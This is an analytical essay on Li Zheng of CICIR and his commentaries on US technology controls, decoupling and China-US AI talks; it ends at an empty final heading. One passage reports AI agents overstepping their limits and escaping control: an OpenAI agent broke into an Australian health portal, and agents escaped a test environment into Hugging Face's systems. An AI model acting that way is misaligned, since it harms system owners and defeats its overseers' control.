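# Li Zheng of CICIR on US technology policy and China-US AI competition

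## Who Li Zheng is and what the articles respond to

Li Zheng (李峥) studies the United States at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing. Li writes short commentaries, in English and Chinese, about American politics and technology policy and what they mean for China. Much of this writing follows the US-China dispute over technology. Since 2019, Washington has steadily restricted the sale of chips and other advanced technology to Chinese firms, and the two countries have argued over how far their industries, laboratories and, lately, AI developers should stay connected.

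Li's English articles run in China-US Focus, an opinion site that the China-United States Exchange Foundation publishes from Hong Kong. Li has also written in Chinese for Huanqiu, the website of the newspaper *Global Times*. CICIR publishes a monthly journal, *Contemporary International Relations* (现代国际关系), which carries longer work by the institute's researchers and outside scholars.

### Posts and subjects

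The byline of *China's Growing Cyber Security Concerns* (Li, 2014), published by China-US Focus in May 2014, lists Li as an "Assistant Research Fellow", and a note at the foot of the article places Li in CICIR's Institute of American Studies. By 30 July 2021, Li was an associate researcher (副研究员) at the same institute, according to the Huanqiu byline on the article that appeared in English as *Biden Wants To Change Tracks in US-China Technology Competition* (Li, 2021). In Chinese research institutes, that rank is one step above assistant researcher and roughly equal to an associate professor.

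The English site China-US Focus still lists Li as "Assistant Research Processor", presumably a slip for "professor", on an author page whose newest article dates from March 2026. The same misspelled title appears beside a May 2015 article, so the site most likely uses one title per author for all articles, old and new. The Huanqiu byline is therefore better evidence of Li's rank, though it is five years old and Li may have been promoted since.

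Li writes about many subjects. The ten articles that China-US Focus lists between October 2020 and June 2022 include pieces on foreign talent, green energy, vaccines, ageing societies, the US midterm elections and famine. Ten more, from April 2023 to March 2026, include pieces on AI, climate displacement, the dispute between Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and the balance of power. Roughly seven of the twenty deal directly with technology or science policy. Li is an Americanist who often writes about technology, and the articles are stronger evidence of how a Chinese specialist interprets Washington than of the technology itself. CICIR has a separate Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies that covers technology. Its director, Li Yan, also writes about AI for China-US Focus, so the two are easy to confuse when a citation gives only the surname.

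The earlier technology articles are about cyber security. The 2014 piece came out after reports that the US National Security Agency had spied on Chinese leaders and on Huawei, the telecoms company that later became the main target of American restrictions. Li reviewed a year of events that had alarmed the Chinese public: the exposure of the American surveillance programme PRISM in June 2013, a failure in January 2014 that cut Chinese users off from .com and .net sites for hours, the end of Microsoft's support for Windows XP, and the security flaw Heartbleed. In Li's account, people worried about dependence, because none of the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's address system was in China and most Chinese users relied on an operating system that an American company could stop maintaining.

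Li thought this could either help or harm relations between the two countries. A shared fear of attacks might make it easier for Beijing and Washington to talk. But China's dissatisfaction with foreign control of core technology might also lead it to build "more independent and a different Internet system", which might cause new conflicts. Li wrote this five years before the United States blacklisted Huawei, and in Li's scenario China pushed for separation in reaction to American surveillance. The passage is too brief and tentative to call a forecast, but it shows an early worry about two technology systems drifting apart. By November 2016 Li was arguing in China-US Focus that the two countries needed to work together in cyberspace despite Trump's likely lack of interest in international cooperation.

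### CICIR and the Ministry of State Security

The most detailed public description of Li's employer is the Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). The Center was then the US intelligence office that analysed foreign media. According to the profile's summary of CICIR's website, the institute dates from 1980. Its listed functions include writing research reports, taking commissions from the government, submitting results to "relevant government departments", granting degrees, and hosting foreign diplomats and scholars. In 2011 it had 380 staff, 150 of them research fellows or associate research fellows.

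CICIR's main subject is the United States. According to the Open Source Center, 53 percent of the articles on foreign topics in CICIR's Chinese journal between June 2009 and December 2010 were about the United States. So Li works in the part of the institute closest to its main subject.

CICIR also belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chinese media rarely mention this, and the evidence for it varies in quality. Two Hong Kong monthlies reported that CICIR does intelligence analysis for the ministry but disagreed about whether it is the ministry's "Eighth Bureau". The Open Source Center considered at least one of the monthlies prone to sensationalism. David Shambaugh, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote that the ministry pays most of CICIR's bills but that its main customer is the Communist Party's top foreign policy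 body, the Foreign Affairs Leading Group. Geng Huichang, who became Minister of State Security in 2007, was CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993.

The best single piece of evidence of CICIR's tie to the ministry is probably a January 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of China's official Xinhua News Agency, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. More recently Interpret: China, a translation project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has called CICIR a bureau of the ministry and credited it with "significant influence on state and Party leadership thinking about foreign policy". There is little doubt about the tie, but it doesn't show how much influence any one researcher has. A 2006 ranking at a forum of Chinese think tanks put CICIR sixth in the country for influence, so the leadership had other sources of advice.

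I don't think an article by Li shows much about what the Chinese government thinks, and there is a concrete reason for this beyond my own opinion.

CICIR advises China's leadership through a separate channel. Lee (2020), in *China's think tanks*, recounts a May 2020 press report about an internal paper that CICIR wrote for officials. The paper warned of a wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak that could tip relations with the United States into confrontation. A signed column in China-US Focus is for foreign readers, and its author has good reason to argue China's case persuasively.

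Li's tone seems to vary with the audience. In January 2021 Li told the English-speaking readers of China-US Focus that technology and politics should not be bundled together. Six months later, in Huanqiu, Li told Chinese readers that President Joe Biden's approach called for more vigilance. Two articles are thin evidence, and Biden had only just taken office when the first came out, but it is worth checking which language a judgement first appeared in.

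Readers can reasonably treat the articles as the views of a well-placed specialist, within the limits of what such a person can publish. The articles can show which arguments were circulating in Beijing, but readers need the government's own words to establish its position. Li sometimes quotes these. The 2014 article, for instance, cites President Xi Jinping's statement that without cyber security there is no national security, which is official policy, and then gives Li's own reading of how the new policies would affect relations with Washington.

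The same caution applies to CICIR's journal, which publishes many articles by outsiders. For example, *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (Liu, 2024), on the graduated character of Biden's technology strategy towards China, was written by a doctoral student at Nankai University. Publishing an article in the journal does not make its views CICIR's position, let alone Li's.

### Other scholars with the same name

"Li Zheng" is a common name in roman letters, and another Li Zheng has written on the same subject. *全球疫情冲击背景下美国对华“脱钩”战略与应对* (Wang and Li, 2020), published in *Northeast Asia Forum*, examines the American "decoupling" strategy during the pandemic. Its second author is 李征, then a doctoral student in economics at Jilin University. The two names differ in their second Chinese character but would look the same in an English footnote.

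The Chinese characters 李峥 rule out some other people named Li Zheng, but not all. Sun Yat-sen University (2022) has an assistant professor 李峥 who works on energy and environmental policy, and Hainan University has a 李峥 who develops anti-corrosion coatings and is a 副研究员, the rank Li held in 2021. Affiliation is the safest way to identify him. A text credited to Li Zheng of CICIR is his, but if it gives only the name 李峥, other evidence is needed, such as the subject.

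### The American controls, 2019 to 2024

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods and technologies abroad or require a licence for it. In this dispute the goods are mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. The list lets the department restrict a single company, whereas controls on a product apply to any Chinese buyer.

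Decoupling means deliberately cutting technology, trade, investment and research ties between China and the United States. The Stanford project *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* uses the word more loosely, for the growing separation of the two technology ecosystems, which can result from direct or indirect moves. The distinction matters when judging a forecast, because the two systems can drift apart even under a government that says it does not want to decouple.

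"Small yard, high fence" is the more selective policy of tightly restricting a narrow set of critical technologies and leaving the rest open. In the Huanqiu article, whose English translation uses "high walls", Li identifies the idea in an American report from November 2020 that also proposed "selective decoupling". The Biden administration later adopted the slogan.

The first big step came under Trump. Wang and Li give the details up to 2020, and Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, covers the Biden years:

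- **May 2019:** The Commerce Department puts Huawei and 68 of its subsidiaries, in 26 countries and territories, on the Entity List. It then repeatedly delays the full ban, which Wang and Li put down to the cost for American suppliers.
- **May 2020:** A new rule requires a licence from any company that supplies Huawei with products containing American technology. A week later the department adds 33 more Chinese organisations and individuals to the Entity List.
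- **October 2022:** The Biden administration introduces controls on advanced computing chips and on the equipment for making them. These apply to China as a whole.
- **October 2023:** The administration tightens the chip rules, which now cover processors that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first limits.
- **December 2024:** The controls expand to high bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors), more chipmaking equipment and software tools.

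According to Cai, the first Trump administration mostly asked who might obtain a technology and dealt with firms and transactions one at a time, while Biden's officials asked what limits China's AI capability and targeted each stage of the process that produces it. Cai also criticizes the "small yard" slogan, because the yard kept growing as the US brought chips, machines, software and memory under control in turn. Cai is a critic of the policy, but the list of measures supports this point. The controls have kept changing, and Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, reports a new set on AI and semiconductors in November 2026.

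Li's January 2021 article on technology and politics came out two days after Biden's inauguration, when the Huawei measures were the main precedent and nobody outside government knew how much of Trump's policy would survive. The Huanqiu article followed six months into Biden's term, more than a year before the chip rules of October 2022. Li's forecast for Trump's second term appeared on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office and about six weeks after the last of Biden's 2024 controls.

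## Decoupling and the change of US strategy, 2020 to 2022

### The case against decoupling

Li's articles on decoupling begin in October 2020, in the last months of Trump's first term, with an attack on techno-nationalism, the idea that technology is a national asset which a state must protect from foreign firms and governments. Li called it an extreme form of protection, according to a *China Times* report of 3 October that appears in the University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *techno-nationalism*.

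Five days later, Li (2020) made the full argument in *Keeping One's Head in the Tech Arena*, a response to the Clean Network. This was a State Department plan to keep Chinese companies out of American phone carriers, app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables. Li thought the plan was impractical and had no legal basis. He was worried that Washington had gone from restricting particular companies, such as Huawei, to excluding companies because they were Chinese.

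Li gave three reasons why the United States reversed its long-standing support for the free flow of data. First, years of neglecting basic research had weakened its lead in some frontier technologies. Second, global opinion had shifted towards putting information security ahead of commercial interests. Third, Washington thought it was more likely to win by limiting its rivals' innovation and overseas markets than by innovating further itself. Nine months later, Li attributed almost the opposite belief to Biden.

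Li called the resulting policy "digital decapitation", in which a government uses its monopoly over a key technology to cut a foreign company off from suppliers and finance. He objected mainly to the precedent. Other countries can't copy the method, but they can retaliate against American technology giants through market access, finance or data rules. The pressure also made China more determined to support its own innovation, which over time would weaken the monopoly the policy relied on.

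Decoupling also applied to people. In *U.S. Brain Blocking Isn't Smart*, Li and Zheng Yi (2020), who works on the world economy at CICIR, criticised the visa limits and investigations that Chinese students and scholars had faced since 2018. They described a "brain circulation" in which Chinese researchers trained in America, some returned to build up their fields at home, and their students went to America in turn. They argued that blocking it would hurt American innovation, though the damage would take a long time to show. They thought the real motive was domestic politics, because the Trump administration believed that diverse universities favoured progressives. They gave no evidence for that motive, though they complained that Washington had given none for its claims about Chinese students and military technology.

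As Biden took office, Li (2021), in *Avoiding Tech Fatalism*, argued against the view that the two countries were already in a technological cold war that would force everyone else to choose sides. Li feared that this belief could become self-fulfilling, but saw reasons for hope. Biden talked about investing in research instead of blaming China, so Li expected him to pay more attention to how tough measures hurt American innovators and to "show more restraint". Both countries suffered from cyberattacks and might resume cooperation against them. Technology supply chains had also held up through the pandemic.

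Events soon undercut Li's supply-chain argument. A month later Biden, who wanted to rely less on China, ordered a review of weak points in critical supply chains, as two Fudan University scholars, Shen and Mo (2022), recount in *The Biden Administration's Scientific and Technological Competition Strategy toward China*. Li had also called for a broad, high-level dialogue on technology, but relations were too poor for that. In *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment study based on interviews with 33 former officials, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) conclude that diplomacy with Beijing foundered for the first two years. By July, Li himself was less hopeful about restraint.

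### What Li thought Biden had changed

The Huanqiu article of 30 July 2021 starts from Biden's complaint that, in about thirty years, the United States had fallen from first to eighth in the world for research spending as a share of GDP, while China had climbed from ninth to second.

In Li's reading, Biden and Trump saw the same Chinese threat but differed over what America could do about it. Biden kept all of Trump's measures against Chinese technology companies. But Biden's team didn't believe that decoupling would by itself bring factories and skilled people home, or that it would slow China down. They thought the contest depended on the traditional strengths of American innovation, which the government would have to stimulate.

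Li wrote that Biden would widen the gap between the two countries' "gas pedals", meaning whatever speeds up their technological progress, "from both the positive and the negative side" (从正反两方面). The English translation leaves out this last phrase, which most naturally means speeding America up and holding China back. So Li thought that denial would continue, but that investment now mattered more, and that China should be especially wary of it because the effects would attract little attention at first.

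### The two American reports

Li credited much of the change to two private reports from around the time Biden took office. Li's Chinese text attributes the earlier one to a technology group under a "China task force" of the US Congress, while the English translation correctly names the Working Group on Science and Technology in U.S.-China Relations. That report, *Meeting the China Challenge* (2020), was the work of 28 specialists whom the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego had brought together under a Task Force on U.S.-China Policy. The China scholars Susan Shirk and Orville Schell chaired the task force, which had no connection with Congress. Li or an editor probably confused two bodies with similar names. The attribution to Congress also contradicts Li's previous sentence, which describes both reports as non-governmental.

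Li summarised the main argument accurately. The working group blamed American weaknesses on US policy errors. It proposed raising federal research funding, which had fallen to 0.61 percent of GDP in 2018, to at least 1 percent. It opposed "radical decoupling" and recommended a "small yard, high fence" approach, by which it meant keeping barriers to foreign talent and investment few and narrow. Shen and Mo trace the slogan to Robert Gates, Barack Obama's defence secretary, and credit Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America with applying it to Chinese technology in 2018. Sacks was also a member of the working group.

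Li left out a recommendation that turned out to be very important. The working group wanted the United States and its allies to impose strict export controls on the machines for making advanced chips, and to apply them to every Chinese company, private or state-owned. It would still have let Chinese companies buy finished chips for civilian use. The chapter on AI repeated the proposal on the grounds that American, Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and that China couldn't build an independent supply chain without the most advanced machines.

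The other report was *Asymmetric Competition*, by the China Strategy Group. According to Qu's *US-China tech war*, the group was an informal circle that formed in July 2020 under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, though Li calls it a think tank. Axios' *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021) counted fifteen participants, all writing in a private capacity. They considered some separation of the US and Chinese technology sectors "both inevitable and preferable". They also proposed easier immigration for skilled workers, supply chains centred on allies, and a club of twelve technologically advanced democracies.

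Li took four "dimensions" of competition from this report but did not define them, so the meanings below come from his examples and from ordinary usage:

- **Choke points** (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck") are inputs that one country controls and the other can't replace.
- **Zero-sum competition** is rivalry in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Li places digital finance, digital markets and digital applications here.
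- **Security risks** are the dangers of relying on a rival's technology or letting a rival use one's own.
- **Accelerators** are technologies that speed up progress in many other fields. Li's example is new generations of chips, which help defence, communications and AI.

Li also noted the report's emphasis on nonlinear progress. A small lead in a basic technology with many uses can grow into a very large one, so such technologies deserve early funding.

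Both groups wanted their reports to influence US policy. The working group wrote for the next president's transition team, and Schmidt assembled the other group to inform the Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). Jason Matheny, whom UC San Diego named as a co-author of the working group's report, became a senior White House official for technology and national security. This doesn't prove that the reports caused any particular policy, but Li had picked documents by people close to the new government.

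### Research money and chip subsidies

Li's evidence that the advice was becoming policy was mostly planned spending. The version of the Endless Frontier Act then before Congress would put $190 billion into basic research over five years, through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy, NASA and other agencies. Biden's budget would give the NSF $10.2 billion, a rise of 20 percent. Subsidies and tax breaks for semiconductors would total more than $50 billion.

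The semiconductor figure was accurate. The Endless Frontier Act grew into the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022. Chivvis and Hsia put its funding for chip manufacturing at $52.7 billion, which Congress appropriated in the act itself.

For research, by contrast, the act authorised roughly $170 billion for science agencies over five years, fairly close to Li's number, but an authorisation only allows Congress to provide the money later, and Congress mostly didn't. The $10.2 billion for the NSF was a request, and the spending law of March 2022 gave the foundation about $8.8 billion, a rise of around 4 percent. In fiscal year 2024 it received about $9.1 billion, although the act had authorised more than $15 billion.

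Li wrote of an "exponential" leap and treated a bill and a budget request as if the money were certain to come. That is an odd mistake for a specialist in American politics, since Congress often authorises far more than it spends. It also weakens the article's main argument, because outside the chip industry the investment Li wanted China to watch for mostly did not come.

Li's third piece of evidence was that Washington was moving first on technology rules and digital trade to push the two digital economies apart. He wrote that this was already happening but gave no example.

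### Talent, a split system and strong AI

Li expected all this to create three dangers for China, the most immediate being competition for talent. Rising American research budgets would have a "siphoning effect", drawing talent and projects from all over the world, so China would have to work harder to attract researchers. (The translation says America would be "robbing the world of Chinese talent", but Li wrote of global talent.) In October 2020 Li and Zheng had predicted nearly the reverse, that American barriers would drive talent elsewhere. The two forecasts are consistent if Biden replaced Trump's barriers with money, but most of the research money didn't come.

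The figures on Chinese graduates don't show a new siphon either, because America's pull was already very strong. The working group reported that 83 percent of Chinese students with American science and engineering doctorates were still in the United States after five years, and 90 percent of an earlier group after ten. In July 2024 the state magazine Beijing Review gave a five-year figure of about 90 percent for the graduates of 2020, but five years had not yet passed, so the number must describe earlier graduates or people's plans. Such high stay rates also suggest that "brain circulation" was fairly weak among people with doctorates.

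Li and Zheng's warning about barriers has American support. In a paper for the Quincy Institute, Denis Simon argues that openness gave the American system a decisive advantage in talent. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports his conclusion that separating American science from China may be destroying a strategic asset. His argument is about what makes a research system strong, but it doesn't establish how many people left because of the restrictions.

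The next danger was a split in the global technology system. Li thought the two countries would invest in different things and connect to the rest of the world in different ways, until their technologies shared few ideas, markets or users. He was right about the direction, and the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), by Jon Bateman, described a partial decoupling as "well underway" by April 2022. In the foreword, Schmidt recalled predicting in 2018 that the internet would divide into a Chinese-led and an American-led half, and wrote that this had "already come halfway true". But Bateman attributed much of the separation to export controls, visa bans and other American restrictions, whereas Li's article had stressed differences in investment and digital rules.

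Li's best forecast was that the United States would stop trying to catch up with China in 5G and applied AI and concentrate on fields that were still immature: strong AI (强人工智能, roughly what Americans call artificial general intelligence), quantum computing and genetic engineering. Chivvis and Hsia found that Biden's officials thought arriving first would matter most in AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology, and that these officials also wanted to win the race to artificial general intelligence.

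Li misjudged the pace of AI. He expected American research spending in these fields to take longer to produce results, which would make it hard for other countries to catch up. OpenAI released ChatGPT sixteen months after the article, and private investment had funded most of the work behind it.

### The chip rules of October 2022

The October 2022 controls are hard to reconcile with a strategy that put investment ahead of denying China technology. According to Chivvis and Hsia, technology officials at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, had settled on their approach by the summer of 2021. At that time, Li was telling Chinese readers that Biden's team doubted decoupling could slow China. The officials had a plan for the first controls ready late that year. They worked in relative secrecy, so Li could hardly have known about the plan, but he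 could have seen the proposal for equipment controls in the report he recommended.

Li had attributed to the whole administration a view held mainly by one side of an internal debate. The Treasury Department expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. Treasury officials argued that if the United States cut off the chips, Beijing would build its own industry and Washington would lose its leverage. Li had made a similar point about Huawei in 2020. The security officials replied that AI capability rose exponentially with computing power, so even small restrictions would have large effects if they came early. Li had admired this nonlinear reasoning in *Asymmetric Competition*, and the security officials now used it to argue for denying China the chips. Biden agreed with them.

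His January 2021 forecast of restraint was slightly more accurate. The dispute between departments and heavy lobbying from chip companies such as Nvidia delayed the rules and made the administration more cautious in introducing them. Biden's team weighed the cost to American industry, as Li had expected, but still introduced the rules.

The phrase about widening the gap "from both the positive and the negative side" fits the outcome well. US officials stopped aiming to stay a couple of chip generations ahead and sought the largest lead they could get, using subsidies at home and controls abroad. Li misjudged the balance between subsidies and controls. His 2020 account of the Trump administration as preferring to limit rivals rather than innovate further describes the chip rules better than his 2021 account of the Biden administration.

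Two other Chinese scholars, Shen and Mo, made the same misjudgement, writing in CICIR's English-language journal that Biden preferred building up long-term American strength to limiting China in the short term. Their article appeared in the November/December 2022 issue, after the chip rules, although they had consulted many of their sources in July. Like Li, they inferred the administration's views partly from think-tank reports, including Bateman's. Bateman had advised Washington to give restrictions only a supporting role, but he also warned that it kept adding new ones without a strategy for where to stop.

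## AI risk and the prospects for China-US dialogue, from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 chip rules, and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. In 2021 Li had expected American research on strong AI to pay off slowly. The speed of progress now alarmed him, and he began to write about the dangers of AI and whether China and the United States could discuss them.

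### GPT-4 and the four principles

Li (2023) wrote in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* that the GPT models had gone through four versions in under five years, each bringing a more than hundredfold gain in efficiency. Li didn't define efficiency. If he meant parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, published figures support the claim for only one step. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but GPT-2 had only about 13 times as many as GPT-1, and OpenAI didn't publish a figure for GPT-4. Still, Li was right that progress was far outpacing Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power every two years.

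Li thought this speed increased both the potential gains and the risks. AI could transform whole industries, but it could also damage social stability. In his view, developing countries faced the harder choice. Waiting would let them learn from richer countries' mistakes, but they might fall behind and become the "earliest victims of technological substitution", and the social effects of AI would reach them anyway.

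This dilemma is the most original part of the article, though Li gives no data for it. He includes China among the countries facing it, which looks odd now, since the dilemma fits countries without an AI industry much better. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems.

The second half of the article sets out four principles that Li draws from Chinese policy:

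- AI should serve people and stay under human control, and developers should deal with ethical problems before they promote a product.
- AI should fit the national development strategy. Li names autonomous driving, machine vision and smart cities as Chinese strengths and admits that China was at an early stage with large language models.
- Regulation comes before growth. China will not let applications that endanger national security, social stability or people's rights develop "in disorder".
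- AI should benefit all of humanity, so China opposes technical barriers and supports common global rules.

These are official positions, though the arrangement is Li's. He says they come from government documents issued since 2019 but names none of them. From this point on, most of his sentences report what China stresses, supports or will not allow. He doesn't criticise any of the principles or consider what happens when two of them conflict. His summary is also selective. On regulation, he mentions privacy, data security and fair algorithms, but according to Remler, China's 2023 rules for generative AI also require systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that subverts state power.

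Among the principles, Li included a forecast that ChatGPT would not change China's vision for its AI industry, which was to use AI to improve economic development and people's livelihoods. He was about half right. China's AI Plus initiative of 2025 fits his description, since it aims to spread AI through government and the economy. But Chinese companies also put great effort into large language models, which Li had treated as a path for others.

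### Cooperation without trust

In autumn 2023, Li made a more personal case for dialogue with the United States. *Sci-Tech Sector Holds Most Promise for Peace* (Li, 2023) uses the film *Oppenheimer*, then showing in China, to defend the two countries' 1979 Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement. Li compares the first Trump administration's investigations of scientists with Chinese links to McCarthyism. His main point is that the two governments signed the agreement with "zero mutual trust" and built trust through the cooperation that followed, which implies that distrust is a poor reason to refuse talks.

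A month later, in *Turning a Page?* (Li, 2023), he described how such talks might continue despite American domestic politics, which he considered the most persistent source of trouble. He recommended joint working groups on concrete problems, and clear public messages to make it harder for politicians to distort the results. He also thought both governments should admit that they were competing and keep the competition within limits. Less than two weeks after the article came out, Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI.

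In July 2024, Li predicted in *The Future of China-U.S. Sci-Tech Cooperation* (Li, 2024) that the science agreement would protect less and less joint research. He urged both sides to safeguard basic research and to define more clearly where national security begins. The agreement lapsed that year, and the two governments renewed it in December, as *Landmark US-China science pact renewed in rare bright spot for relations* (Hammer, 2024) reported. The new version runs for five years and covers only basic research. It explicitly excludes critical and emerging technologies, according to *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024). This provides the clearer boundary Li wanted, but the agreement can no longer support much of the joint AI research he also wanted.

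### Why AI is harder than climate or cyber security

Li made his fullest argument about AI talks in *Navigating the Complex World of AI* (Li 2024), published on 9 January 2024, two months after the San Francisco summit. He understood the American position to be that the two countries could cooperate on AI while competing elsewhere, as they had eventually done on climate change and cyber security. He doubted that this approach would work for AI, and gave different reasons for different time horizons.

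In the near term, nobody can reliably measure the risks of AI, while its benefits are large and obvious, and every country is afraid of missing them. Governments therefore resist binding rules like those they accept for climate change and cybercrime. They also have little reason to press China and the United States to agree on such rules, so the two countries would have to want the talks themselves.

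The long break in official talks after May 2024 is consistent with this, and third countries don't seem to have ended it. Li didn't foresee that a sudden advance in AI capabilities might change minds in Beijing and Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that by May 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning about attacks on American banks.

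In the medium term, Li expected AI to spread beyond anyone's control. The field depends heavily on open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, and on international collaboration between scientists. He concluded that "transnational tech elites", rather than countries or companies, would have the most direct influence on how AI develops. Governments would struggle to trace a danger to its source, and agreements between states would not be enough to protect the public.

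Li was right about the spread of AI. Chinese developers now release powerful models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. But he badly underestimated the importance of companies. All seven developers in Remler's assessment are companies, and when Trump sought commitments on AI safety in September 2026, he got them from the heads of six American companies.

Li's long-term worry was strategic risk, his term for AI dangers that could damage whole societies. He wrote that some experts feared above all that AI would escape human control, spread and wreck the digital systems most countries depend on. The breakthrough that made this possible might surprise every regulator, and the benefits of AI would then immediately fall to zero. He cited a UN advisory body's conclusion that it was impossible to list every AI risk.

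Nothing on that scale has happened, but two smaller cases in 2026 show that the worry about surprise was reasonable. In June an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians in September, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Lu, 2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. In July OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. An open Chinese model helped contain them, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

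### Can export controls reduce the danger?

Li concluded from this that the most important AI risks don't come from competition between countries, and that export controls "simply cannot eliminate strategic risks". He doesn't spell out every step, but his reasoning seems to be that an AI can escape from its makers in any country, so denying chips to one country doesn't remove the danger. He added that splitting the world's technology into separate systems might make matters worse, because some development would take place where neither regulators nor leading experts could see it.

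Li addresses most of his requests to Washington and none to Beijing alone. He says the United States should stop depriving other countries of their right to develop AI and accept that controls are the wrong tool for the gravest risks. He wants the two governments to discuss risks at different levels and time scales, give priority to the strategic ones and lead a global effort to deal with them. He also wants them to encourage joint research and contacts between companies, universities and think tanks.

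The strongest American answer is that advanced AI in China is itself a security risk, so limiting it makes the world safer. Remler argues the first point in detail. Chinese law obliges every company to assist the intelligence services, and the Communist Party wants civilian advances in AI to reach the army. Chinese models can already help with offensive cyber operations. Agents built on models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, were twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. Because the Chinese models are free to download, they can do harm without any decision by the Chinese government. These risks justify controls if advanced AI needs computing power that China can't easily replace, as Biden's security officials believed.

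Li and Remler mostly discuss different dangers. Li has the better argument about the risk of humans losing control of an AI, since controls on China could not have prevented either of the OpenAI incidents. But he never considers what a government might do with AI on purpose, so he can't show that the most important risks have little to do with competition. A model with weak safeguards is also more dangerous than a well-protected one, no matter who builds it.

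Export controls could also help without eliminating a risk, since delaying a dangerous capability by a year would give others time to repair their software. It is uncertain whether the controls have caused that long a delay. More than three years after the chip rules, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, a model compatible with Huawei chips, which scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. Remler wants Washington to judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail. By that standard, an American lead offers limited comfort. His six recommendations concern testing, warnings and sharing information, and include no new export controls.

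### From Geneva to a two-year silence

China and the United States held the first meeting of their intergovernmental AI dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations discussed the risks and global governance of AI, and each side published its own account. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the session to "setting up the table", with no quick results expected.

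Two months later, in the July article on science cooperation, Li counted the Geneva talks among several new contacts that were surviving while American controls tightened. He also made a more practical proposal than in January, suggesting that the two governments hold a regular dialogue on sensitive technologies, share information and compare their assessments of the risks. He thought this might stop one country from misreading the other, though it wouldn't give either absolute security.

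Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* records that the governments later agreed to arrange a second round. That round did not take place under Biden. The most important statement on AI from that period came in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

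Then the official talks on AI stopped. Li had warned in July 2024 that cooperation on technology would face a harsher climate whichever party won the American election, and that competition tended to become overwhelming under Republicans. The first judgement looks sound, but the second doesn't explain the AI talks well, because Biden's government held no other session in its remaining eight months after Geneva, and Trump revived the dialogue.

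### The revival and the Chinese proposals of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesperson spoke broadly of promoting AI and improving its governance. Bessent was more specific and wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports. Li's medium-term worry was similar, although Bessent wanted governments to manage the risk and Li had doubted that they could do so alone.

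Two scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy offered more detailed plans than Li's. Xiao Qian would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where the two countries' interests overlap most. The countries could agree on which critical infrastructure is off limits to AI-enabled cyber operations and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable actions. A joint technical group could compare methods for testing models, and designated contact points in each government could handle emergencies. Xiao also criticises Washington for seeking talks while adding sanctions, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own. Li's articles contain no comparable criticism of Beijing.

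Sun Chenghao begins with nuclear weapons in Sun (2026), *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. He proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and working out which uses of AI in nuclear command systems are unacceptable, since a complete ban is unrealistic. His agenda is much narrower than Li's on military matters but at least as broad on civilian ones, including jobs, climate, public health and ethics.

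Xiao's plan is the easiest to carry out because each part could go ahead without the others. Li's January agenda required China and the United States to lead the world together, but they have been moving apart. China has launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington regard as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on technology supply chains. Li's July 2024 suggestion that the two countries regularly exchange information is now more realistic than that agenda.

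In an essay published just before Trump's arrival, CICIR also argued that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could bring the world to an effective system of governance. This resembles Li's position, but aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the essay to the institute and doesn't name him, so it is not evidence of his views.

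### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

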